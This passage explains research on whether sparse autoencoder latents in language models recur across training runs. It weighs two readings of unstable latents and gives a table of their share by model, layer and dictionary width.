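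One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in another SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it shows that a latent with a high-scoring description can lack a close match in another SAE, but not how often this happens.

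In GPT-2, about 1,020 of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents (64%) had a description that scored above 0.7, compared with 77% of the stable latents. This threshold is low. It takes ten correct answers out of 14, and always giving the same answer could be enough because the passages are unevenly divided between active and inactive ones. Still, a filter that removed all unstable latents would remove many that a researcher could describe about as well as the ones it kept.

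It would also remove rare latents more often than common ones, much as consensus NMF can lose a program that only a few cells use. But many rare latents recur, because frequency predicts stability only weakly.

One reading of this evidence is that unstable latents are mostly by-products of the text. They respond to word fragments and punctuation and contribute little to the model's predictions, and Heap and colleagues showed that even an untrained model can produce latents with good descriptions. On this reading, stability is a useful filter, and the good descriptions that Paulo and Belrose found are weak evidence for keeping unstable latents.

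The other reading is that many unstable latents represent real patterns, but they vary between runs because the dictionary is too small to hold all such patterns or because there are several equally good ways to divide them. Unstable latents from different runs do lie in much the same subspaces. A model that receives words as fragments also has to represent those fragments, so a latent for words beginning with "Tro" may be part of how the model identifies names. If this reading is right, discarding unstable latents removes real information, and masking them has little effect because each one is rarely active.

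If lack of room is the main cause, wider dictionaries should have a smaller share of unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this share for three models, with three layers and three widths for each:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
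| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The share of latents that were unstable fell with dictionary width in the earliest layer tested of every model and rose in the latest. Early layers are closer to the input and probably have more latents for particular words and fragments, so lack of room may well explain much of the instability there. That explanation doesn't fit the later layers, unless the wider dictionaries needed more training. Even in layer 4 of GPT-2, where the share fell, the number of unstable latents rose from about 3,600 to 5,800 as the dictionary grew fourfold, so the extra room did not make the original unstable latents disappear.
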